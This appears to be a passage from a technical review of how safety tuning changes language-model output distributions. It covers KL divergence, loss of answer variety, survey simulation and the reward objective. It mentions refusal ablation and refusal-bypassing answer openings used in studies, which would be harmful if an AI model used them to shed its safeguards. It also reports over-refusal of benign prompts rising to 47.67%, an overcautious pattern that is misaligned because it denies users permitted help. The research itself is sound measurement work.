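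An early peak can appear even without any difference in training. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the small model Qwen3-0.6B with a copy of itself that had a safety instruction in its prompt. Both copies were given the unprompted model's answers to 500 harmful prompts. A symmetric version of KL divergence between their predictions peaked in the first 10 tokens and decayed after about 30. The two copies had identical weights, so a fading gradient can't have caused this. More likely, once an answer is under way, the words already written constrain what comes next more than the instruction does. The same effect probably explains part of the early peak seen after fine-tuning.

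Fu and colleagues also checked whether divergence depends on the particular words or only on their position. They subtracted the typical divergence at each position from the divergence for each token. A large excess remained for words that open a compliant answer, such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and for formatting marks such as the asterisks used for bold type.

A model can have information about harm late in an answer even where divergence is low. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) provides evidence of this from hidden states, the numbers a network computes internally for each token. Partway through an answer, researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The deeper they inserted it, the more clearly the hidden states at the marker separated harmful answers from harmless ones, while those at the last ordinary token remained hard to separate. Comparing output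 distributions would miss this information.

### Base-favoured tokens

A KL curve shows where the distribution moved but not which tokens lost probability. *Rethinking Deep Alignment* tries to fill this gap with base-favoured tokens, the paper's name for those more likely under the base model than under the tuned one. The researchers counted them at each position for harmful prompts and for benign instructions, with these approximate results:

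| Position in the answer | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First three tokens | 45 | 30 |
| From about the 16th token on | 35 | 25 |

The vocabulary of these models has more than 100,000 tokens, so the counts must cover only a short list of leading candidates. The paper interprets the higher counts on harmful prompts as a sign that safety training is less complete there. But the harmful prompts came with added answer openings designed to get past a refusal, so some of the gap may come from the openings rather than the topic. The mismatch between Llama releases may also contribute.

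The term "incomplete" is also questionable. Probabilities add up to 1 in both models, so wherever the distributions differ, some tokens must be more likely under the base model. If safety training cuts the probability of a harmful word from 0.3 to 0.001, that word becomes base-favoured even though the training worked as intended. The number of such tokens is better evidence of how widely the distribution changed than of how incomplete the training was.

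In a related measurement, the KL divergence between the tuned and base models fell by roughly 70%, from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 later. On harmful prompts, the count of tokens that tuning made less likely fell by only about 22%. Late in an answer, then, tuning still lowers the probability of many tokens, but by smaller amounts. Most of these tokens are punctuation and formatting, so a researcher who checks only for harmful vocabulary will miss much of the change.

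### Whether a larger divergence is better

Keeping the divergence high throughout an answer might make safety training less fragile than shallow training. Qi and colleagues tried this by training Llama 2's chat version on 256 examples in which the answer begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal, along with ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other behaviour. The divergence on later tokens of harmful answers rose considerably. In a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

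Sun and colleagues' method, SAVeR², trains models that write out their reasoning before answering, most of them versions of DeepSeek-R1. After a short supervised stage, reinforcement learning rewards four things on harmful prompts: reasoning that identifies the risk, the absence of malicious content, agreement between the reasoning and the answer, and useful advice within safe limits. The training also includes mathematics, coding and other general tasks, and removes the part of each safety update that would interfere with those tasks.

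The resulting divergence from the base model stays high throughout answers to safety prompts and very low on general ones. Average scores on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests barely changed, from 65.5 to 64.8 for the 7B model and from 73.4 to 73.8 for the 14B model. Sun and colleagues conclude that the change on harmful prompts is deep and that general ability is intact. The evidence that ability is intact is good, but the depth of the change is harder to judge because the supervised stage teaches the model to assess the request, name and justify the risk, refuse, and suggest an alternative. A base model would rarely follow that pattern, so some of the sustained divergence probably comes from the new reasoning format.

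This pair of curves can miss over-refusal, because general prompts about algebra or code don't test for it. The original 7B model refused 4.67% of benign prompts, many of them chosen because they resemble harmful ones. After SAVeR² training without benign examples of that kind, it refused 47.67%. Adding such examples lowered this to 22.33%, and the average safety score dropped only from 99.0 to 96.1. A researcher should therefore plot a third curve for legitimate questions on sensitive topics. High divergence on that curve would be a reason to read the answers.

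Even on that third set, KL divergence can't show whether a change is useful, because it compares probabilities without regard to what the tokens mean. Suppose a base model answers the paracetamol question with the right dose 80% of the time, a recommendation to ask a pharmacist 10% of the time and a wrong dose 10% of the time. One tuned model gives these answers 20%, 70% and 10% of the time, and another 20%, 10% and 70% of the time. Both have a divergence of 1.08 nats from the base model and give the right dose less often, but the first usually recommends asking a pharmacist, while the second usually gives a dangerous answer.

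Differences in style also account for much of the total divergence, so a model could get a high score largely because it phrases things differently. In *EOPSA* (2026), which compares a model with a safer teacher, safety-related tokens made up 29.0% of the diverging tokens and 48.3% of the total KL divergence. More than half of the divergence came from function words and other tokens with no clear connection to safety.

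Another experiment in *Rethinking Deep Alignment* shows the risk of treating divergence as a goal. Lowering the scores of base-favoured tokens during generation raised the divergence to about 10 at the start of an answer and 6 later on. This is almost automatic, because the method pushes the tuned model away from the base model wherever they disagree. Most general test scores moved by less than a point, but the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell from 68.0 to 66.8, and the score on ToxiGen, which tests whether a model can recognise hateful statements about social groups, fell from 53.3 to 48.6. The ToxiGen loss would matter particularly to someone who needs the model to moderate abusive text.

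A measure with a direction avoids some of these problems. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) takes each token of an unsafe answer and computes

δ(k) = log P_unaligned(y_k | x, y_<k) − log P_aligned(y_k | x, y_<k)

A positive value means safety training made the token less likely. With the paper's new training schedule, the average over tokens 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the baseline of 3.3 means a typical unsafe token had become about 27 times less likely. So training that counts as shallow can still have a substantial effect well into an answer.

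This measure doesn't show what replaced the lost tokens, and a large positive value counts as success only if the text really is unsafe. The same calculation also works on text that someone wants the model to keep producing. A researcher who needs realistic abusive messages to test a filter can run real ones through both models, and a nurse's employer can do the same with correct dosing advice. Large positive values would then mark the words that tuning has made less likely.

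## Checking variety and fit to human answers and human writing

Response homogenisation is a loss of variety in the answers a model gives to the same prompt. This doesn't matter to someone who asks for the daily limit on paracetamol, because they want the same number every time, but it matters to anyone who uses a model to simulate a survey or to write abusive messages for training a filter. Researchers can measure how much variety was lost by comparing the model's answers with those of the pretrained model, then check whether enough remains by comparing them with real answers or messages.

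### Variety lost since pretraining

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) asked the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B the same 200 questions, ten times each. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, such as the belief that swallowed watermelon seeds are dangerous. A program then clustered similar answers. It counted two answers as similar if at least 40% of the distinct pairs of adjacent characters found across the two appeared in both.

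The ten answers formed 9.26 clusters on average for the base model and 3.58 for the tuned model. The share of questions on which all ten answers fell into one cluster rose from 1% to 28.5%. Liu worries mainly about programs that look for errors by asking a question several times and checking whether the answers disagree. Such a program misses a mistake that the model repeats in every answer.

Liu concludes that alignment caused the drop. But the comparison covers all of Qwen's tuning, so it can't isolate the effect of safety training. Liu acknowledges that it can't isolate preference training either. TruthfulQA has some questions about health and law, but a safety policy would restrict few of them, so refusals are unlikely to explain much of the change.

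Results for other models make safety training look even less likely as a general cause. The table gives Liu's average number of clusters at each stage, with the share of single-cluster questions in brackets.

| Starting model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 9.26 (1.0%) | no public checkpoint | 3.58 (28.5%) |
| Mistral 7B, tuned as Zephyr | 9.28 (0.0%) | 8.63 (1.5%) | 8.01 (4.0%) |
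| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned as Tülu 3 | 9.46 (0.0%) | 9.02 (0.0%) | 9.31 (0.5%) |

Tülu 3 kept nearly all of its base model's variety, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. Its developers had trained it on enough safety data to raise its safety score by about 18 points. So, at least by this measure of variety, a model can go through substantial safety training without becoming repetitive.

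Liu blames DPO in particular, because Zephyr's single-cluster questions increased most at that stage. But the number of clusters fell by about the same amount in both of Zephyr's stages, and it rose in Tülu 3's later stages, which also included DPO. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found a different pattern in the Think version of Olmo 3. Supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety in meaning, and DPO removed only another 4%.

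The size of the effect in Qwen is also uncertain. The main comparison cut answers off at 40 tokens. When Liu repeated it on 50 questions with longer limits, the share of questions whose answers all fell into one cluster dropped from 32% at 40 tokens to 10% at 100 and 8% at 200, and the average number of clusters rose from 3.02 to 8.30. At 200 tokens, the tuned model's answers were close to the base model's in variety. The paper's abstract gives 33.5% at 200 tokens on 200 questions, which is hard to reconcile with the 8%.

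The clustering method matters just as much. On the original 200 questions, the single-cluster share was 28.5% using shared characters but 6% to 9% when a separate model judged whether the answers implied one another. On the full set of 790 questions, it was 40% using shared characters and 79% using embeddings. In another check, Mistral's tuned version had a single cluster on 63.3% of 30 questions at a threshold of 60%, although the main results give it 1% at a looser threshold of 40%. A stricter threshold can only split clusters, so the two runs must have measured similarity differently or used dissimilar answers. Qwen's tuned model is probably more repetitive than its base, but the 28.5% figure can't be interpreted without the answer length and the clustering method.

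Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from each of 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints. Where a program could check the answers, they compared the variety among all of them with the variety among the correct ones. After they removed the wrong answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of short Python exercises. Most of the loss on the Python exercises therefore came from the model making fewer errors.

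Variety in wording can rise while variety in meaning falls. On a creative writing task, the Think version's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. It was writing much the same story in different words, which a measure based on shared wording would not detect.

The Olmo results also allow a rough comparison between contested and factual questions. The Think version's answers lost 78% of their variety in meaning on PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, and 79% on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. If safety training were the main cause, we would expect a larger loss on PRISM.

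### A harmless question as a control

A question that no safety policy covers makes a useful control. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked 15 pairs of base and tuned models for a random whole number between 1 and N. Every number should be equally likely, so any narrowing of the answers is a failure to do what the user asked.

Ansari calculated the probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. For the number 17, for example, the calculation is

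P(17) = P("17" | prompt) × P(stop | prompt, "17")

and it adds up the same product for the version of "17" that begins with a space. Without the probability of stopping, the figure for 1 would include cases where the model was on its way to writing 17. The base models saw two worked examples, and the tuned models' replies began with a ready-made "Answer:", so both had to produce a number at the same point.

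All 15 tuned models spread their number choices less evenly than their base versions did. For numbers from 1 to 30, Gemma 3 4B's total variation distance from an even spread rose from 0.135 to 0.966, just below the maximum of 0.967, because the tuned model put practically all its probability on 17. Tuned models also almost never picked multiples of 10, which base models had picked about as often as chance would predict. People choose unevenly too, but they are much less predictable than a tuned model that nearly always picks 17. In the psychology studies that Ansari cites, 28.4% of 1,770 people who had to name a digit chose 7.

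A fall in entropy on questions about drugs or elections is therefore poor evidence that safety training had an effect, because tuning also narrows the answers to neutral questions. The difference between the falls on the two kinds of question would be more informative. If tuning lowers entropy by 1.0 nat on neutral survey questions and by 1.4 nats on sensitive ones with the same number of options and a similar starting entropy, safety training might explain the extra 0.4 nats. Repeating the measurement on a model trained without the safety data would test that explanation.

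### Survey answers as the target

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets of human answers into a benchmark. They include opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles. The models have to predict how a whole group of people answered each question. The score compares the model's error with the error from guessing that all the options are equally popular:

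S = 100 × [1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, equal split)]

A perfect prediction scores 100, and the equal split scores 0. Take the invented survey question from earlier, where people's answers split 40/30/20/10. The equal split is 0.20 from people in total variation. The pretrained model's distance of 0.05 gives it a score of 75, and the tuned model's distance of 0.50 gives it −150. (SimBench itself divides by the average distance for the whole dataset, which stops the score from exploding when people are almost evenly split.)

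Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of the 45 models, scoring 40.8, and ten models did worse than the equal split. To measure the effect of tuning, Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and sorted the questions by normalised entropy, which is the entropy of people's answers divided by the maximum possible for that number of options. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when every option is equally popular.

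Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people largely agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and reached zero at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which for a yes-or-no question is a split of about 76 to 24. Above that point, tuned models scored worse than their base versions. The 40/30/20/10 question is well above it, with a normalised entropy of 0.92. Many contested political questions probably are too, but so are plenty of harmless questions about taste, and the analysis doesn't separate them.

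Hu and colleagues then divided the average effect of tuning into two parts. Tuning lowers the entropy of a model's predictions, which tends to lower the score, by an estimated 1.74 points on average. Its other effects add 6.46 points, a gain they attribute mostly to models following instructions better. The net gain is about 4.7 points, so an average over all questions would make tuning look helpful even to a researcher who studies only divisive ones.

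This division is valid only if nothing else affects both a model's entropy and its score, which is hard to guarantee. Hu and colleagues also used different methods for the two kinds of model. They read the base models' probabilities for each option, but asked the tuned models to state percentages, such as "Option A: 30%", because tuned models did considerably better that way. Some of the 6.46 points may therefore come from this difference in method.

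### Stating percentages and answering as individuals

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested both ways of asking on the same models in *Emulate or Estimate?*, using 59 questions about the economy from a Pew Research Center survey. For estimation, the model stated what percentage of people would choose each answer. For emulation, it played one respondent at a time in an interview, and another model sorted its replies into the survey's options. The table shows the average total variation distance from people's real answers, so lower is better.

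| Model pair | Estimation, base | Estimation, tuned | Emulation, base | Emulation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |

An equal split would have scored 0.271. The tuned models did much worse than that when they played individual respondents, even at a high temperature of 1.5. The base models only about matched the equal split on this measure, but they did better on Wasserstein distance because their errors tended to fall on neighbouring answers.

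Two of the three tuned models could state how opinions are spread more accurately than their base versions, so tuned models evidently still have this information. But they don't reproduce that spread when they answer as individuals. SimBench tested tuned models only on stating percentages, so its results probably understate the problem for anyone who wants to simulate a thousand respondents one at a time.

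Tuned models also exaggerated the differences between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, to about twice their real size, while base models shrank them to about 70% of that size. The groups in a population simulated with a tuned model could therefore resemble stereotypes, with too little disagreement within each group and too much between groups.

A base model's answers can also vary more than people's do. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) followed Llama 3.1 70B through Tülu 3's training stages on questions from the World Values Survey. The base model's answers had 1.22 times the spread of people's answers. Supervised fine-tuning cut this to about 0.59, and preference training raised it slightly, to about 0.64. The first part of the fall, from 1.22 to 1, brought the model's spread closer to people's, but someone who compared the tuned model only with the base model would count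 the whole fall as damage.

Further training on survey answers can restore some of the spread, but not always. In that study, the most accurate model had this training and still kept only half of the human spread. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a better result for questions about everyday matters such as public transport and vacant lots. Before survey training, the average variance of the simulated answers was 0.06, compared with 0.10 for real people, and 85% of simulated respondents said they walked "a few times a week". Survey training raised the variance to 0.09. Even so, a statistical test could tell the simulated answers from the real ones on at least 21 of the 22 questions, compared with 20 before, which is possible because answers can have nearly the right variance and still fall in the wrong places on the scale.

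### Surveys with refusal behaviour removed

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of safety training. Ku and colleagues came closer by editing the refusal behaviour out of three tuned models and giving the edited and original versions the same survey. The editing method finds a direction in a model's internal activity that separates requests it refuses from requests it answers, and removes that direction.

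The survey covered Taiwan's 2024 elections. For each respondent, the model received a demographic profile and answers to 28 questions, then predicted the respondent's answers to 14 others. The prompt also included the overall distribution of answers to help the model calibrate its predictions. In the table, accuracy is the share of predictions that exactly matched the real answers, and spread is the standard deviation of the predicted answers divided by that of the real ones.

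| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, edited | Spread, original | Spread, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 45.2% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 45.4% | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 52.0% | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Removing refusals reduced prediction accuracy by 6.1 percentage points for gpt-oss and 2.3 for Gemma, and hardly changed it for Qwen. If safety training had been suppressing realistic answers, accuracy should have risen. The spread moved towards the human value in gpt-oss and away from it in the others.

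The falls in accuracy don't necessarily mean that safety training helps models predict surveys, because editing a model's internal activity can damage other abilities. After the edit, both gpt-oss and Gemma were less accurate than always picking the most common answer, which is right 46.6% of the time. Removing an unrelated direction from each model would have shown how much the editing itself lowers accuracy. The edit may also leave other effects of safety training in place, such as a preference for moderate opinions.

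On the most sensitive question, respondents placed themselves on a scale from 0 to 10 between independence for Taiwan and unification with China. The original models matched the answers of only 23.3% of respondents on average, while a random forest, a conventional statistical model trained on other respondents to the survey, matched 56.1%. Ku and colleagues suspected that safety training made the language models hedge. But after the edit, Gemma's accuracy rose from 12.0% to 18.5%, while that of gpt-oss fell from 28.2% to 18.6%. With about 600 respondents, neither change is likely to be sampling noise. Hedging may have contributed to Gemma's low accuracy, but it can't explain the models' low accuracy in general. Ku and colleagues now give more weight to the difficulty of predicting answers on an 11-point scale.

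The random forest also had too little spread, at 0.72, even though it had no safety training. Any method that predicts the most likely answer for each person will tend to miss unusual answers. Some of the narrowing in simulated surveys therefore comes from the prediction task.

### Social desirability bias

Even a model whose answers vary as much as people's do can lean towards answers that sound good. Survey researchers call this social desirability bias when people do it, for example by overstating how often they vote. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) measured it in three tuned models by simulating 5,441 respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies survey.

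They first labelled the socially desirable end of nine questions. Their measure, the desirability gap, is

D = [S(model) − S(people)] / Z

where S is the average desirability of the answers and Z is the length of the scale. When only one option counts as desirable, D is simply the difference in how often the model and people choose it. GPT-4.1 mini's gap of +0.198 on health insurance, for instance, means it supported more government spending about 20 percentage points more often than the real respondents did. Unlike KL divergence or total variation, the gap has a sign, so it distinguishes a model that sounds too virtuous from one that sounds too harsh.

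The average gap was positive for all three models: +0.224 for Llama 3.1 8B, +0.187 for GPT-4.1 mini and +0.117 for Llama 3.1 70B. The 70B model's figure is low partly because positive and negative gaps cancelled out. For example, it supported gay marriage less often than respondents did. Its average absolute gap was 0.178.

Asking what "this respondent" would think instead of "what do you think" reduced the average size of the gap by 0.064 for Llama 8B and 0.043 for GPT-4.1 mini, but not for Llama 70B. Survey researchers often promise people that nobody will judge their answers, but the same promise increased GPT-4.1 mini's gap by 0.065. Researchers should therefore test techniques from human surveys on a model before using them.

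The bias is hard to separate from political leaning because the desirable answer was also the more left-leaning one on every question. The questions on drug addiction and gender roles are better for separating the two, because left- and right-leaning respondents differed only slightly on them. GPT-4.1 mini had a large positive gap on drug addiction (+0.301) and a slightly negative one on gender roles (−0.048). So political leaning probably doesn't explain all of the bias, but two questions are too few to be sure.

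The study also doesn't show that safety training caused the bias, because it included no base models. A pretrained model might already have the same bias from its training text. The pattern is widespread, however. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 18 models' answers with people's answers to established surveys. All 18 models leaned towards socially desirable answers, and 17 were more averse to harm than people were. The bias grew with model size in both Qwen families tested.

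In SimBench, even the best models often predicted people's answers to questionnaires about Machiavellianism and belief in conspiracies worse than a guess that split answers equally among the options. Hu and colleagues suggest that alignment may stop models from simulating people with such unflattering traits. But the models were also very poor at predicting how funny people find jokes, which is harder to blame on safety training, and GPT-4.1 predicted answers to a right-wing authoritarianism scale very well.

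Researchers can measure without human data how far a model's answers shift when it is told to make a good impression. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave models the same personality questionnaire with instructions either to answer honestly or to make a good impression, and compared the scores. They also built a version that pairs equally desirable statements, so that neither choice makes the model look better. This kind of test could be run on a base model and its tuned version, though a base model may not follow the instructions well enough for the result to mean much.

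### Abusive text as the target

Detoxification systems rewrite abusive messages in neutral language while keeping their meaning. Training one requires many pairs of abusive and neutral sentences, which are slow and unpleasant for paid writers to produce. *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›* (Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko, 2025) tested whether language models could write the abusive sentences instead.

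They had versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Cogito turn neutral sentences into abusive ones. Some sentences came from ParaDetox, a dataset of abusive messages with neutral versions written by people, and others were negative reviews from the SST-2 dataset. They then trained the same small model on each synthetic dataset in turn to detoxify text, and tested it on real messages from ParaDetox. The joint score combines how often the output is free of abuse, how well it keeps the meaning and how fluent it is.

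| Training data | Joint score | Meaning kept | Different insults in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.481 | 0.634 | 390 |
| Synthetic, from ParaDetox sentences | 0.428–0.459 | 0.619–0.645 | 293–367 |
| Synthetic, from SST-2 reviews | 0.322–0.362 | 0.472–0.559 | 326–386 |

Human data gave better results than synthetic data in every comparison. Pletenev and colleagues report a drop of up to 30% with synthetic data and attribute it to the models' small, repetitive vocabulary of insults. For example, Qwen3 32B used one swear word 15,413 times, while the most common term in the human data appeared 6,080 times.

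Their own figures only partly support this explanation. The worst results, about a third below the human baseline, all came from the SST-2 reviews, where the main problem was that adding abuse to an already negative review often changed its meaning. These reviews were also a different kind of text from the test messages. With ParaDetox sentences, which are a much fairer comparison, the drop was between 5% and 11%.

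The number of different insults doesn't track performance closely either. Qwen3 32B's SST-2 data had 386, nearly as many as the human data, but led to a joint score of 0.338. The best synthetic dataset, from Cogito, had 310. Not every model was unusually repetitive. The most common term made up 56% of the uses of the top five terms in Qwen3 32B's data, compared with 41% in Llama 3 8B's and 42% in the human data. A limited vocabulary probably does some harm, but a fair test would vary only the vocabulary and keep the source sentences the same.

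Refusal can't be the whole cause, because Pletenev and colleagues had already suppressed it in all the models that wrote the abusive text, using the same basic technique as Ku and colleagues. Safety training might still have made the insults blander or more repetitive. But model-written text tends to have a limited vocabulary on any subject. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that, whichever model wrote it, synthetic text gains new words much more slowly than human text as the amount of text grows. To isolate the effect of safety training on insults, a researcher would need to give the same rewriting task to models trained with and without the safety data, and compare only the answers that weren't refusals.

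Refusal is a serious obstacle unless someone suppresses it. *ToxiLab* (2024) had older open models write political messages and hate speech for training detectors. It reports that Llama 2 13B produced usable political examples at least 85% of the time but usable hate speech at most 10% of the time, and that Gemma 7B refused to write hate speech at all. Mistral 7B produced usable examples of both at least 85% of the time. Llama's success with political messages shows that it could follow the general instructions, which suggests that safety training caused its low rate on hate speech.

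Fine-tuning Mistral on a mixture of real hateful, violent and sexual messages made its synthetic data more useful. For detectors trained on that data, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.534 to 0.835 for sexual content and from 0.608 to 0.672 for hate speech. Fine-tuning on hate speech alone didn't improve hate speech detection, where the best score was 0.590. Mistral had rarely refused before fine-tuning, so most of the improvement probably came from learning what real messages look like. *ToxiGAN* (2026) offers the hypothesis that safety training also weakens the abusive text that models do write.

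Researchers can also add variety through the prompt. *PersonaHate* (2026) has models write hate speech from the point of view of many invented characters. More varied characters led to more varied text, and the models refused less often.

How closely synthetic abuse must resemble real abuse depends on its purpose. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested how models behave when a user's otherwise innocent task contains harmful text. The researchers had uncensored models rewrite 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan, and a moderation program still classed 184 of the rewrites as harmful. On those 184 pairs, they found no significant difference between the results for real and rewritten posts. The rewrites started from real posts and kept their meaning, so they may have preserved much of the original variety. Training a filter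 is harder, because the filter must also recognise insults that models haven't generated.

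## Finding out why the distribution moved

How a developer should bring a tuned model's answers closer to people's depends on why they differ, which the size of the difference doesn't show. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model was too weak, the developer can strengthen it. If raters preferred stock phrases, a stronger penalty would only reduce the effect, and the developer would need different preference data to remove the cause. If one or two other models wrote all the supervised examples, neither change would help much.

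### The training objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β D(π‖π₀)

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to a given prompt, π(y) is the tuned model's probability of giving the same answer, R(y) is the reward for that answer, and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The starting model is the model before this stage of training, often one that has already been instruction-tuned.

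*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best possible π. It treats each π(y) as a variable and adds a term λ(Σ π(y) − 1) to keep the probabilities summing to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

R(y) − β (ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every answer, solving for π(y) puts them into a single constant, Z:

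π(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The new probability is therefore proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β). Suppose a model can answer the paracetamol question frankly, hedge or refuse, and the reward favours caution:

| | Frank | Hedged | Refusal | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| Tuned, β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.10 |
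| Tuned, β = 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

For β = 0.25, the three exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 54.60. Multiplying them by the starting probabilities gives 0.50, 2.22 and 10.92, and dividing by their sum, 13.64, gives the last row. Always refusing would receive the full reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.25 × ln 5 = 0.40, for a score of 0.60, compared with 0.65 for the mixture in the table.

The same reward makes refusals more common in both cases, but at β = 1 the answers become slightly more varied. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Comparing two projects' values of β therefore requires knowing the scale of their rewards.

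Without a KL penalty, a model's best strategy is to give only the answer with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They recommend the penalty as the solution because it turns training into a Bayesian update, in which the starting model is the prior and exp(R/β) is the evidence.

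Later work is less reassuring about the penalty. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to explain mode collapse, in which a model puts nearly all its probability on one or a few answers. The ratio between two answers' probabilities changes exponentially with the difference in their rewards. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of just 0.01 multiplies that ratio by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

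Answers with equal rewards also keep their starting ratio. If the starting model generates "I can't help with that" nine times as often as an answer suggesting a pharmacist, and both get a reward of 1, the tuned model should keep the nine-to-one ratio whatever the value of β. Giving good alternatives the same reward as stock refusals therefore won't make them equally common.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and the penalty only opposes it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. This is true but not very helpful in practice, since at β = 0.1 the frank answer in the example would appear about once in 9,000 attempts.

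The formula also assumes that the network can represent the ideal distribution exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers the case where it can't and each answer is either valid or invalid. With a small β, a slightly higher share of valid answers can outweigh a large loss of variety. At β = 0.001, going from 99% valid to 100% offsets the penalty for an extra 10 nats of divergence from the starting model. If the reward counts only safety, repeating one stock refusal is an easy way to reach 100%. This prediction is qualitative, and how far a real model would go depends on the network and how long it trains.

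DPO's loss comes from the same optimum, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows. Rearranging the formula gives

R(y) = β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z

and the last term cancels when DPO compares two answers to the same prompt. Supervised fine-tuning works differently. It minimises D(examples‖model), so the model learns to reproduce whatever mix of answers the examples contain. If supervised examples made a model repetitive, the value of β in a later stage isn't to blame.

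A direct test of the objective is to repeat the training with a different β and nothing else changed. For any two answers a and b, the formula predicts

ln[π(a)/π(b)] − ln[π₀(a)/π₀(b)] = [R(a) − R(b)]/β

In the example, the log-odds of a refusal over a frank answer rise by 4 at β = 0.25 and by 1 at β = 1. If a fourfold increase in β barely changes the shift in a real model, either the objective isn't the main cause or training ended well short of the optimum. Weak training signals at later tokens could be one reason it fell short.

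*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a chosen level. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, also limits how far the model moves at each step. A researcher who varies the size of the penalty, β, should therefore record the divergence each run reached.

### Preferences for familiar and cautious answers

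The reward itself may favour predictable answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have seen before and to consider easily read text more truthful. Their model of the reward, leaving out noise, is

R(y) = R_true(y) + α ln π₀(y)

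where R_true is how useful the answer really is and π₀ is the base model's probability, which stands in for familiarity. A positive α means that raters give typical answers extra credit.

To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores from HelpSteer, a dataset of ratings. They then checked whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model also tended to be rated more helpful. It did, with α at 0.57 ± 0.07 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 for GLM 4.5.

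This is good evidence that ratings and familiarity go together, but it doesn't prove that familiarity causes the higher ratings, because the more typical of two equally correct answers may also be clearer. The estimates also can't directly predict how much a real model's distribution will narrow, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

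Putting this reward into the earlier formula gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(R_true(y)/β)

The exponent is greater than 1 whenever α is positive, so answers that were already common become more likely and rare ones less likely. Suppose the frank, hedged and refusing answers are equally useful, and take α = 0.57 and β = 0.25 for illustration. The exponent is then 3.28, and the probabilities of the three answers change from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.81, 0.15 and 0.04. A reward for caution produces nearly the reverse result.

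Typicality bias can therefore make a model repetitive without making it refuse more. Where the starting model usually answers, the bias makes refusals less likely. If the cautious rewards from the first example also apply, the three probabilities are 0.20, 0.27 and 0.53, so the model refuses less often than it would with unbiased raters. The bias would increase refusals only where the starting model already refuses most of the time. It could also make most refusals use the same stock wording.

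A researcher can use the two formulas to distinguish typicality bias from the general effect of the objective. The test is to collect equally good answers to a prompt and plot their log-probabilities under the tuned model against those under the starting model. If raters give no credit for familiarity, the slope should be 1, because equal rewards preserve the ratios between the answers' starting probabilities. Typicality bias would make the slope 1 + α/β. The main difficulty is finding answers that are equally good.

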